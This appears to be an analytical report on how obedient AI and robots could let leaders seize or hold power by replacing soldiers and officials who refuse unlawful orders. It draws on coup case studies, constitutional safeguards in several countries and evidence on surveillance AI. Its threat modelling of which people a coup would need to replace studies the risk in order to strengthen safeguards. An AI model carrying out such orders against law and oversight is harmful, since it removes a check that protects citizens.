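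The army's refusal was probably decisive, since a navy can't easily hold inland cities such as Brasília. But the two commanders had good reason to present themselves to investigators as defenders of the constitution, and their accounts reveal little about why they refused. They may have been loyal to democracy, or they may have thought a coup would fail without foreign support.

### Hungary, where no soldier had to choose

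Viktor Orbán gained control over most of Hungary's institutions without needing soldiers. His party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote in 2010 and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which allowed it to write a new constitution alone. Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court, took control of nominations to it, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200. Courts in Hungary and the European Union ruled against the early retirements in 2012, but the government had already filled many of the posts. New electoral rules helped Fidesz keep its two-thirds majority in 2014 with only 45% of the vote. In 2018, friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

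Orbán still needed people to cooperate, but he mostly asked lawmakers to vote, officials to apply new laws, and business owners to buy and donate newspapers. Almost nobody had to break the law or hurt anyone, so there was no obvious moment to refuse. Hungary is therefore a poor guide to what soldiers would do, though it is more useful for understanding how a leader could gain legal control over a government's AI.

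Elections were the safeguard that eventually worked. Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party in April 2026 and accepted the result. Voters could still remove a government under which, by some definitions, democracy had already broken down. Brownlee and Miao's decision to count Hungary as a surviving democracy now looks less hasty than Mounk suggested.

### How much do defections matter?

Statistical research on protest movements supports the view that soldiers often decide the outcome. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared major campaigns against governments and other rulers between 1900 and 2006, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They argue that this is partly because soldiers and officials are more likely to defect (withdraw their support and stop obeying orders) when the protesters are unarmed. Nepstad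 (2012) reports their finding that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defected. Defections had no measurable effect on armed struggles.

The 46 is probably a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 30% of campaigns succeed without defections, the odds of success are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 46 gives about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance. The probability roughly triples, which is still a very large effect.

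But soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing, which could inflate the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all campaigns are strong and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are weak and succeed 16% of the time, for an average of 53%. Soldiers defect in 80% of the strong campaigns and 5% of the weak ones, but their defection changes nothing. Campaigns with defections would still succeed 86% of the time and the rest 29%, an odds ratio of about 15. The case studies help because they show the order of events. Colonel Kim, for example, turned back the helicopters when nobody knew whether Yoon would fail.

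*Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) calls the evidence that nonviolent protest causes defections "limited and mixed". It separates different kinds of disloyalty and finds that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. South Korean soldiers mostly shirked. Automation would remove this kind of resistance least noticeably, because soldiers who drag their feet never have to announce that they are refusing.

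The way security forces are organised also seems to affect whether they defect. In a study summarised by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in a given year of an opposition campaign was 76% for an average country with minimally specialised security forces, but 14% if they were moderately specialised. This seems to conflict with De Bruin's finding that forces outside the regular military make coups harder, though rival forces that watch each other may behave differently from specialists with separate jobs. If the same pattern held for small specialised drone units, their human operators would be less likely than ordinary soldiers to refuse orders.

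### The same cases with obedient machines

Nobody can observe how these events would have gone if machines had replaced the people who hesitated, so the table is reasoning rather than evidence. It assumes machines that obey the leader or plotters whatever the law requires, and that can do the physical work, which today's machines can't.

| Case | People replaced | Would the outcome plausibly change? |
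|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Airspace controllers, assault troops, arrest teams, presidential guards | Yes. Parliament would probably not have been able to vote that night. Keeping power afterwards would have been harder |
| Soviet Union, 1991 | Alpha group, paratroopers and tank crews | Partly. The plotters would probably have taken the building, but not necessarily saved the Soviet Union |
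| China, 1989 | Xu and the units that crowds had stopped | No. The leadership found willing soldiers anyway, though machines might have moved sooner |
| Brazil, 2022 | Army and air force commanders and their troops | Possibly. Bolsonaro would no longer have needed their consent, but he might still have feared the consequences |
| Hungary, 2010–2026 | Few or none before the 2026 election | Little before the election. Afterwards, a leader with an obedient force could have ignored the result, though Orbán did not try to |

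In South Korea, without Colonel Kim's refusals, the helicopters would have landed at about 11 p.m., roughly an hour before there were enough lawmakers to vote to end martial law. Even after 190 had gathered, removing 40 would have left too few. At four soldiers for each lawmaker, that would have taken 160 of the 280 soldiers who went to parliament. By that count Yoon had enough soldiers, but they were not willing to remove the lawmakers.

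What the machines obeyed would matter a great deal. Colonel Kim stopped the helicopters by applying an ordinary procedure that required flights over the capital to explain their purpose, without ruling on whether martial law was constitutional. A system that enforced this procedure without exceptions would also have stopped them, perhaps more reliably than a nervous officer, but one that let the president override it would have let them through. The same applies to the military lawyers, whose objections rested on published law.

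Seizing a parliament is also easier than governing. South Korean unions called a general strike within hours of the declaration, and the army had more than 400,000 other soldiers whose loyalty Yoon could not assume. In the Soviet Union, several republics were already trying to leave, and the plotters had no plan for reviving the economy. Machines that replaced only a few elite units would have solved none of these problems. The reruns therefore suggest that replacing a few hundred people could be enough for a coup to succeed on the first night, but that keeping control might require replacing millions.

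### Orders that nobody gave

These cases all became known because a leader at least started to act. Leaders who expect soldiers and officials to refuse mostly never start, so they leave no evidence for historians or courts to examine. Brazil is a rare known case of a plan that stopped before the leader gave the order, and it became public only because police investigated Bolsonaro and his aides.

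Leaders who never tried because they expected refusal are missing from the records, which could badly distort estimates of how often officers refuse. Suppose 100 leaders would like to use the army against parliament. Ninety never ask because they know their officers would refuse. The other ten ask, and seven are obeyed. Officers refused in three of the ten recorded cases, but they would have refused in 93 of all 100. If obedient machines replaced the officers, all 100 leaders could expect success. Attempts could rise tenfold, and almost all of the increase would come from countries that had seemed to have no problem.

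Other biases make refusal look more common than it is. Officers who took part in a failed coup have an incentive to exaggerate their resistance, as Kwak's subordinates suggest he did. Researchers also tend to study dramatic refusals more than cases in which soldiers quietly obeyed a questionable order. These biases make individual stories of refusal less reliable. But they don't cancel the bias from orders that leaders never gave, which is greatest in old democracies, where leaders have the most reason to expect the army to refuse.

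## Constitutional safeguards in other countries that matter for AI

President Yoon lost power quickly because South Korea's constitution lets a simple majority of lawmakers cancel martial law and two-thirds of them suspend a president. An American president faces neither rule. Other democracies that matter for AI also differ in how fast they can remove a leader, who can strike down the executive's acts, who commands armed force at home, and what emergency powers exist.

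| Country | Quickest lawful removal of the leader | Who can strike down the executive's acts | Who commands force at home | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Party pressure or a vote in the House of Commons | Courts, but they can't annul Acts of Parliament | Ministers command the army; most police forces are local | Regulations lapse within days unless Parliament approves them |
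| France | Two-thirds of parliament, for a grave breach of duty | Administrative courts; the Constitutional Council reviews laws | The president commands the army; ministers run the national police | The president decides alone for the first 30 days |
| Germany | Parliament elects a successor | Federal Constitutional Court and administrative courts | Sixteen states run most of the police | A state of defence normally needs two-thirds of parliament |
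| Japan | A no-confidence vote in the lower house | Courts, which rarely do so | The prime minister commands the troops; prefectures run the police | The constitution has no clause for rule by decree |
| South Korea | Two-thirds of parliament suspends the president, then a court decides | Constitutional Court and ordinary courts | The president commands the army; the police are national | Martial law lasts until parliament votes to end it |
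| Taiwan | Two-thirds of parliament, then a court or the voters | Constitutional Court and administrative courts | The president commands the army; the police are national | Parliament can reject the president's decrees |

It matters a great deal whether emergency powers continue or lapse when parliament can't vote. South Korean martial law continues until lawmakers end it, so Yoon stood to gain by keeping them out of the chamber. British emergency regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them, so a prime minister who blocked the vote would lose the legal authority to use them. But a lapse only changes what is legal. Human officers might stop when the deadline passed, but an AI system would continue unless someone had designed it to stop then.

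### The United Kingdom

British governments stay in office only as long as the House of Commons supports them. When the opposition submitted a no-confidence motion in January 2019, the Commons debated it the next day, according to the Institute for Government's *Confidence motions and parliament*. By convention, a government that loses such a vote resigns or seeks an election.

More often, a prime minister's own party forces the change. Keir Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, after heavy losses in local elections, and Andy Burnham took over on 20 July (Knox, 2026, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*). Burnham, who had the backing of 349 of Labour's 401 MPs, became the seventh prime minister in a decade (Associated Press, 2026, *Why Britain is getting a new prime minister without a general election*). The formal handover takes a few hours and leaves no doubt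 about who is in charge, which would help anyone specifying whom a military AI system should obey.

Britain has few other fixed limits. *Parliament's authority*, published by the UK Parliament, explains that courts generally can't overrule Parliament's legislation and that no Parliament can pass a law that a later one can't change. Labour won 63% of the seats in 2024 with 34% of the vote. A disciplined majority of that size could weaken the courts, rewrite election law or put all police AI under one minister without breaking any law. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, and it can veto a bill that would extend a Parliament beyond five years.

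British judges have more power over ministers than over Parliament. In September 2019 all eleven Supreme Court justices who heard the case ruled that Boris Johnson had acted unlawfully in suspending Parliament for five weeks. Parliament met again the next day.

In an emergency, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers issue regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including seizing property, banning assemblies, setting aside other laws and authorising the use of troops. If there is no time for the usual procedure, the prime minister or another senior minister can issue them alone. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve, and after 30 days in any case. If Parliament isn't sitting, it has to return within five days. Ministers can issue new regulations when the old ones lapse, so a government might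 try to renew them every week, but courts can strike down regulations that violate human rights.

Two of the Act's limits would matter less in an automated state. Emergency regulations can't force anyone into military service or prohibit strikes, so ministers must still persuade people to work and fight, which they wouldn't need to do if robots did both. Parliament also has to renew the law on military discipline every year, a practice that goes back to 17th-century fears of a king with a standing army. If the law lapsed, commanders could no longer punish soldiers for disobedience, but they could still use drones, which operate without the threat of punishment.

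Britain's main AI assets are Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. An American company owns DeepMind, so Britain has limited control over it.

### France

France's president is much harder to remove. Parliament can do it only by a two-thirds vote, for a breach of duty "manifestly incompatible" with the office, and it has never done so. Prime ministers are easier to remove. François Bayrou had the core support of 213 of the 577 deputies, by Verfassungsblog's count, and lost a confidence vote in September 2025, while President Emmanuel Macron stayed in office.

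Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president can take whatever measures "circumstances" require when a grave threat has interrupted the normal working of government. According to the Constitute Project's *France 1958 (rev. 2008)*, he must first consult the prime minister, the heads of both houses and the Constitutional Council, but he doesn't need their consent. Parliament continues to sit, and he can't dissolve the National Assembly. After 30 days, 60 deputies or senators can ask the Council whether the conditions still apply, and after 60 days it examines the question on its own initiative. A coup would normally succeed or fail well before then. The New Statesman criticises the article's vague wording and how easily a president can invoke it.

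Charles de Gaulle is the only French president to have used the emergency powers in Article 16 of the constitution. He invoked them after generals in Algeria attempted a coup in April 1961. The coup collapsed within days, but he kept the powers for five months, which is a warning that emergency powers can outlast the emergency. It is mildly reassuring that he then gave them up.

Other parts of the constitution divide control over the armed forces. The president is commander-in-chief, but the prime minister is responsible for national defence, and the government has the army and civil service at its disposal. This division does little to constrain the president when his party has a majority in the National Assembly. If his opponents control the Assembly, they can usually insist on a prime minister of their own, who could obstruct him.

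These powers could soon matter, because France elects a president in April 2027. The Economist's *How to protect France from an Orban-style takeover* (2026) describes how Macron has been filling senior posts, including the heads of the armed forces and the Constitutional Council, in case the right-wing populist National Rally wins. The party denies any anti-democratic intent and accuses Macron of trying to lock down the institutions. Its leader, Jordan Bardella, wants a referendum on migration that would in effect change the constitution without parliament's approval. A former member of the Constitutional Council calls the Council "the last rampart" against such a move, but it declined to review the result when de Gaulle changed how France elects its president by referendum without parliament's approval in 1962. Marine Le Pen is running for the party despite a criminal conviction, which could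 lead to an unprecedented clash between the executive and the judiciary, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

Riots in October 2026 showed how much the government can do without Article 16. After looting in Paris, Lyon and Marseille, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu called for local curfews (PBS News' *French Prime Minister Lecornu calls for localized curfews in cities* (2026)). He said he preferred these to a state of emergency, which he could declare "if needed" (CNA's *French PM says could declare state of emergency over unrest 'if needed'* (2026)). Macron then announced a ban on demonstrations not organised by trade unions (Euronews' *Violences en France* (2026)). The protests had shrunk by 7 November, when about 7,000 people had turned out nationwide by early afternoon (Topalidou (2026), in *France's fourth consecutive weekend of protests is the calmest yet*). Governments are expected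 to restore order after riots, but a president with worse intentions would have the same powers.

France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

### Germany

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was a response to the fall of the Weimar Republic. Under Weimar, hostile parties could unite to bring down a government without agreeing on another, and the president could rule by emergency decree. Parliament can now dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, and the vote must come at least 48 hours after the motion. Parliament has done so once, in 1982. The procedure is fast, but it works only if the opposition agrees on a replacement.

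Germany also divides force more thoroughly than Britain or France. Each of the sixteen states commands its own police, and a smaller federal force mainly guards borders and railways. The government can use soldiers against insurgents only if the insurgents are organised and armed like a military force and the police can't cope, and either chamber of parliament can order the soldiers to stop. Soldiers must refuse an order if obeying it would be a crime. A chancellor who wanted to seize power would therefore need help from state governments run by rival parties. Automation would weaken this safeguard if the states all bought their police systems from one supplier that the federal government controlled, or if the federal police could replace missing officers with machines.

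Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can annul both laws and executive decisions. Until recently, many of its protections were in ordinary legislation that a simple majority could change. After governments in Hungary and Poland took control of their constitutional courts, Germany's main parties moved the most important rules into the Basic Law in December 2024. The Bundestag, the lower house, approved the amendment by 600 votes to 69. The amendment fixes the number of judges at 16 and their terms at 12 years without re-election, and makes the court's rulings binding on all other authorities. If one chamber fails to elect a judge in time, the other can do so.

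A future majority would now need two-thirds of both chambers to add judges or shorten their terms. But the requirement that judges win a two-thirds vote is still only in an ordinary law, so a simple majority could repeal it and fill vacancies with its own candidates. Capturing the court this way would take years, because the judges' terms end at different times. The amendment therefore protects the court well against a quick takeover but less well against a slow one.

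German companies supply parts that nobody else can easily provide. Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that ASML's most advanced machines use mirrors that only Zeiss makes and lasers from Trumpf.

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's lower house can pass a no-confidence motion by a simple majority, and the cabinet must then resign or call an election. The constitution gives the prime minister no power to rule by decree in an emergency, although the long-governing Liberal Democratic Party has wanted to add one. The prime minister can send troops to keep order if the police can't, but must ask parliament for approval within 20 days. No prime minister has used this power. Courts are a weaker check, since the Supreme Court has struck down only about a dozen laws since 1947. Japan's protection therefore comes mostly from parliament and from rivals within the governing party, who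 often replace prime ministers.

Japan supplies chip factories and is also developing its own AI. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, a project to build AI models for robots. Brookings points out that Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which keeps it exposed to American export controls.

South Korea's system is unusual in combining a powerful president with a fast way to suspend one. Yoon had no lawful way to delay his suspension. In July 2025 lawmakers also changed the martial law statute to bar soldiers and police from entering parliament without the speaker's permission. The change outlaws the method Yoon used and gives soldiers a clear rule to obey, but a president with an obedient force could still ignore it.

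South Korea produces AI models as well as memory chips. Its science ministry, quoted by Brookings, counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

Taiwan's parliament can dismiss the premier by a simple majority, but removing the president takes a two-thirds vote followed by a trial in the Constitutional Court or a recall referendum. The president can issue emergency decrees with the cabinet's approval and must submit them to parliament within ten days. The threat of a Chinese attack gives Taiwan more reason than most democracies to have such powers, but many Taiwanese also remember their abuse under martial law, which lasted from 1949 to 1987.

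Taiwan's Constitutional Court has faced the kind of blockade that Germany tried to prevent. In December 2024 the opposition majority in parliament required at least ten judges to take part in a ruling. Only eight were in office, and parliament had rejected the president's nominees for the other seats. A year later five judges declared the new rule void, but the other three refused to join them. A court in that position might struggle to convince soldiers in a crisis that its rulings are binding. This also matters abroad because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

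### India, Israel, Canada and the Netherlands

India has a huge pool of software engineers and a growing number of data centres. Its most important safeguard is a 1978 constitutional amendment, passed after Indira Gandhi governed under a state of emergency from 1975 to 1977. She jailed opponents and censored the press, and the Supreme Court refused to let detainees challenge their imprisonment. She then called an election and lost. The amendment limited such emergencies to war, external aggression or armed rebellion and required parliament to approve them by a two-thirds vote within a month.

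Israel's strengths are chip design and military AI. It has one chamber of parliament and no complete written constitution, so the Supreme Court is the main check on a governing majority. In 2023 the government passed an amendment limiting the court's power to review government decisions, even though thousands of military reservists had threatened to stop volunteering if it did. The court struck the amendment down in January 2024 by eight votes to seven.

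Canada has major AI research centres, the developer Cohere and an AI safety institute. In February 2022, its government showed how easily a state can use emergency powers through private companies. It invoked the Emergencies Act against truckers who were blocking central Ottawa, and banks froze protesters' accounts without a court order. The government ended the emergency after nine days. Almost two years later, a federal court found that the decision to invoke the Act was unreasonable.

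The Netherlands matters to AI mainly because of ASML. Dutch courts can't test Acts of Parliament against the constitution, though they can test them against human rights treaties. Coalition politics is a stronger check. No party has won a majority of seats in over a century, so a prime minister always depends on partners who can leave.

### China

China has no independent institution that can remove or overrule its leader. The army belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and takes orders from the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and Xi's more important party posts never had one. Party committees supervise the courts, and in 2017 the chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western ideal.

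China is therefore already close to power concentration, so a forecaster should ask how much Xi still depends on other people. The threat to an autocrat usually comes from inside the regime. Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. In China in October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong died, the unit that guarded the leadership arrested his widow and three of her allies on their rivals' orders.

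Xi has reduced his dependence on any particular general. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022, but by the end of January 2026 investigations and expulsions had left only Xi and one other. The purges show that he can dismiss almost anyone, and that he has to keep watching his officers. He still needs investigators to gather evidence, guards to make arrests and commanders to accept the result. The army also pairs commanders with political commissars, which makes it harder for either to act alone.

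Obedient AI could replace many of the people in that system. This would remove the last people able to stop a disastrous decision or depose a leader, but it would not show up as a breakdown of democracy. Party elites have good reason to resist, since the same AI could be used against them, but they may have little chance to if the leader presents automation as military modernisation.

China also has the industrial base to build robots in large numbers. Brookings cites figures showing that China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about two million in operation. These robots do work like welding and lifting and can't police a city, but the factories and suppliers that produce them would help a country build robots that could.

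### Could allies check a captured leading state?

Someone who seized the US government would still face other countries. Several writers hope that countries with a key part of the AI supply chain could use it to influence stronger countries. The Bennett School (2026) argues that such countries can have much more leverage than their diplomatic weight suggests. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the chain to gain influence.

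The best test so far is discouraging. Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations over ASML's sales to China between 2022 and 2024. The Dutch restricted the sales largely because Washington pressed them to. The United States could have imposed its own rules on ASML's machines because they contain American technology, an option one official called a "pistol on the table". It did so in October 2023 and again in December 2024. None of the American officials said fear of Dutch retaliation had kept them from acting sooner. The main reason was President Biden's commitment to alliances.

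That restraint depended on who was in the White House, and a leader who had just seized power at home would be unlikely to show it. Dylan concludes that a country has real leverage over a rival only if the rival can't easily replace what the country supplies, the rival would suffer more from a cut-off, and the country could survive retaliation. ASML's machines meet the first condition, but they depend on a light source made in San Diego. Japan and South Korea also rely on American troops for their defence.

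Still, allies might do more in a worse crisis than the ASML talks suggest. The Dutch were arguing mostly alone, over one company's exports to a third country. If several suppliers believed their own independence was at stake, they might accept much greater losses and act together.

They would also need time. Suppose a country's computing capacity normally doubles every year. If it could get no new chips for t years, it would have

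(1/2)^t

of the capacity it would otherwise have reached. That is 71% after six months and 25% after two years. A boycott could therefore matter in a long contest, but it would hardly affect a coup that was over in a week.

Computing capacity outside the United States could help sooner, because other countries could use it to run their own AI. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in other democracies for this reason. But being located abroad doesn't make a data centre independent. The Bennett School notes that the Cloud Act, an American law, applies to data stored abroad on American-owned servers. According to Brookings, Anthropic suspended two of its models for everyone in June 2026 after the US government barred foreigners from using them, because the company couldn't check users' nationality. Allies would do better with chips they own and models they can run themselves. Brookings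 mentions open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a fallback.

Brookings reports that five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while the European Union hopes to raise about €30 billion for AI "gigafactories" over several years, roughly a twentieth as much. An independent effort might also meet American opposition. In a draft letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI, the State Department wrote that no one could commit to Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain agreement, while belonging to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

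A simple formula shows how much resilience abroad can affect a global estimate. Let c be the probability that someone captures the leading AI state, d the probability that its lead is then too large for other countries to matter, and f the probability that they fail to check it when they could. The probability of global power concentration by this route is

c × [d + (1 − d) × f].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 2%, d is 30% and f is 40%. The total is about 1.2%. Halving f to 20% lowers it to about 0.9%, and perfect allies would lower it only to 0.6%. If d were 90%, halving f would lower the total only from 1.88% to 1.84%.

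The size of d depends mainly on the speed of AI progress. 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case in which a country keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and grows faster than everyone else until it has more than 99% of the world's resources, though it lists many complications that make this less likely. Brookings describes the best Chinese open-weight models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain, so no country has such a monopoly today. That could change within a few years if automated research let one project pull far ahead.

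The value of f should also reflect the state of the allies at the time. Nord and colleagues find democracy declining in seven EU member states and list Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries with newly apparent declines. The think tank ECFR, in *If Marine Le Pen wins*, expects a National Rally government to be hostile to the EU and a disruptive partner for its neighbours. If the same political trends weaken the United States and its allies at the same time, the allies will be least able to help when their help is most needed. In the example above, suppose f is 40% on average but 60% in the cases where someone has captured the United States. The total then rises from about 1.2% to 1.4%.

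## What governments already do with AI, in democracies and autocracies

Governments already use AI to search tax records, recognise protesters and suggest military targets. If strong institutions restrain the political use of AI, democracies should already be using it differently from autocracies, years before AI could replace an army.

Governments can use AI to help officials, for example by summarising files for someone who still makes the decision. They can also use it to watch citizens, by recognising their faces or number plates, or to replace a person who could have refused an order. People who discuss this evidence often conflate these uses, but only replacement removes the cooperation that courts and legislatures depend on. A government with thousands of smart cameras may still need police officers to make every arrest.

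### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues looked for systems that used machine learning or similar statistical methods for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. They wanted cases from a range of political regimes with enough public documentation in English. They followed each system through ten stages: conception, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state.

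At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six characteristics of authoritarianism: executive control over force, weaker accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, control of information, repression of people before they have acted, and the exclusion of minorities.

| System | What it does | Features that enabled abuse | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Reads number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Users give vague reasons for searches, which defeats audits | Expanding |
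| Facial recognition vans, United Kingdom | Help 13 police forces find suspects in public | No dedicated law, and wide discretion for operators | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Flags possible welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Cancelled after bias audits |
| Lavender, Israel | Recommends people in Gaza as military targets | Loose definition of a militant, and hurried human checks | Reportedly out of use |
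| IJOP, Xinjiang | Combines police, medical, phone and utility data | Targets Uyghurs explicitly, using arbitrary signs of suspicion | Expanding |
| Sfera, Moscow | Lets metro passengers pay with their faces | Police use civilian data, and the law exempts them from its limits | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. In the United States, informal sharing of Flock data gave federal agencies a way around state privacy laws. This weakens federalism as a safeguard, because a state can't withhold help from Washington if a local police department or homeowners' association passes on the data.

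Six systems are enough to show that such features can exist in a democracy, but not how common they are. The researchers also chose types of system that were already under suspicion, and left the study of features that restrain abuse for later work. Officials formally shut down only Amsterdam's system. This is weak evidence in favour of democratic institutions, because four of the six countries are democracies, so a single shutdown unrelated to the type of regime would have had a two-in-three chance of happening in one.

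The systems differed more in their consequences than in their features. IJOP contributed to mass detention, while the Dutch developers found their system's bias during testing and the city abandoned it. Only the Dutch and British systems are known to have had outside evaluators. This fits the view that institutions affect what governments try less than they affect whether anyone can find a project's faults and stop it.

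### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on whether surveillance AI works comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million government contracts for purchases of facial recognition and compared them with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture (an area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of spread, security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

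It was harder to find out whether the AI then reduced unrest, since the places that bought most of it were also the most restless. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Their main result is approximately

U = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A,

where U is unrest, W is how much the weather favours protest, and A is the amount of AI that local security agencies already had. All three are in standard deviations from the average. Where A is 0, an increase of 1 in W raises unrest by 0.92. Where A is 1, it raises unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where agencies had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no detectable effect either, so the result probably doesn't just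 reflect better-run or more modern places.

The estimate of a one-quarter reduction is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to about half. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Recorded protests in China have since risen. A Sky News analysis, cited by Tibetan Review, found 48% more protests in the first 11 months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024. Freedom House counted 60% more protests over unpaid wages in the four months before the 2026 Lunar New Year than a year earlier. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this rise that AI has not given Beijing the total control some people feared.

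These numbers are unreliable because they come largely from social media. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 protests in the second quarter of 2026, 45% fewer than a year before, but it attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign. It estimates that the campaign halved the number of protest posts on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. Even a real increase in protests would not contradict the earlier study, because a weak economy could cause more protest everywhere while AI kept the increase smaller than it would have been without it.

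Carrozza and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that the Communist Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations to keep people under control. The party built this network long before it had AI, and surveillance has made the people in it more effective.

An MIT economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because surveillance now requires fewer police and lets them discourage unrest before it starts. A forecaster who judged repression by visible violence could then conclude that a government had become milder when it had become better at controlling people.

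### Who buys surveillance AI after protests

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same economists, comes closer to testing whether institutions restrain governments. It covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, including 250 from China and 215 from the United States. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI in the same year by about 7 to 10 percentage points. Mature democracies showed no such response.

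Mature democracies still bought a lot of surveillance AI, averaging 18 deals each against 8.5 for the other countries. The timing of their purchases differed, which suggests that their governments were not mainly reacting to protesters. This is evidence that institutional strength predicts restraint. The evidence is weaker for the United States because the data cover only imports, and American agencies can buy from American companies. The data also end in 2021, before American democracy ratings fell sharply.

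Elections became less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The economists don't claim that AI caused this, since a government that is becoming more repressive may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. They also found that 1 of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. If imports made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 11% of the time.

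Carrozza and colleagues think AI is most dangerous in countries that are already becoming less democratic. China spent decades building its surveillance system, but other governments can now buy much of a similar system ready-made. V-Dem already classes India as an autocracy. Police there used vans with facial recognition to scan crowds at recent youth protests, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter*. Activists are challenging this use of facial recognition in two court cases, which would be hard to imagine in Xinjiang.

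### American agencies and the courts

In most of the documented American cases from 2025 and 2026, AI helps officials or monitors people. In March 2025 the State Department started "Catch and Revoke", which uses AI to review foreign students' social media accounts. In April Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) hired the software company Palantir for about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, which combines records to help officials decide whom to deport.

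Such programmes can need more staff than their publicity suggests. When academic associations sued over the arrests of pro-Palestinian students and scholars, an ICE official testified that the agency had moved analysts from other duties to review more than 5,000 names. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their political speech.

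Governments also use AI for some routine work in personnel and benefits. NBC News reported in January 2026 that an AI tool had assigned ICE recruits with no police experience to a short course meant for former officers. The same month Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began using AI companies to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. A clinician must still approve any refusal. The scheme went ahead even though a House committee had voted to deny it funding.

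Lawsuits have mostly concerned the data that agencies feed into such systems, and the results are mixed:

- **Health records.** A federal judge in California limited the use of data from Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, in immigration enforcement. He then told 22 states and the administration to agree on how far his order should reach, as Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports.
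- **Aid recipients.** A New York judge let the health department share their information with Homeland Security, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm (Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).
- **Voter rolls.** A judge in Washington struck down a Justice Department policy of collecting states' voter records and checking them against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*.
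- **Social Security records.** In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, see them while a lawsuit continued.

Courts restrained the administration in two of these four cases, but each order covers only one set of data. Congress could have set a general rule but did not. Inspectors general would normally look for misuse inside the agencies, but Trump had dismissed many of them in January 2025.

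### Replacing a person who could refuse

The clearest American example comes from the Internal Revenue Service and involves very little AI. In June 2025 its acting chief lawyer refused to give ICE the addresses of 7.3 million taxpayers because he found legal defects in the request, and two days later he lost his position. ProPublica, which reported this in July, also obtained plans for a computer system that would answer such requests in bulk with little human review.

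In August the IRS gave ICE about 47,000 addresses. A judge later found that the IRS had broken the law more than 40,000 times, in some cases by handing over an address when ICE had entered random numbers as the ZIP code (lamplighter, 2026, in *DC Circuit Rules IRS Data Sharing Plan with ICE Unlawful*). A careful clerk would probably have rejected those requests, but a program that checks only whether the ZIP code field is filled in would accept them all.

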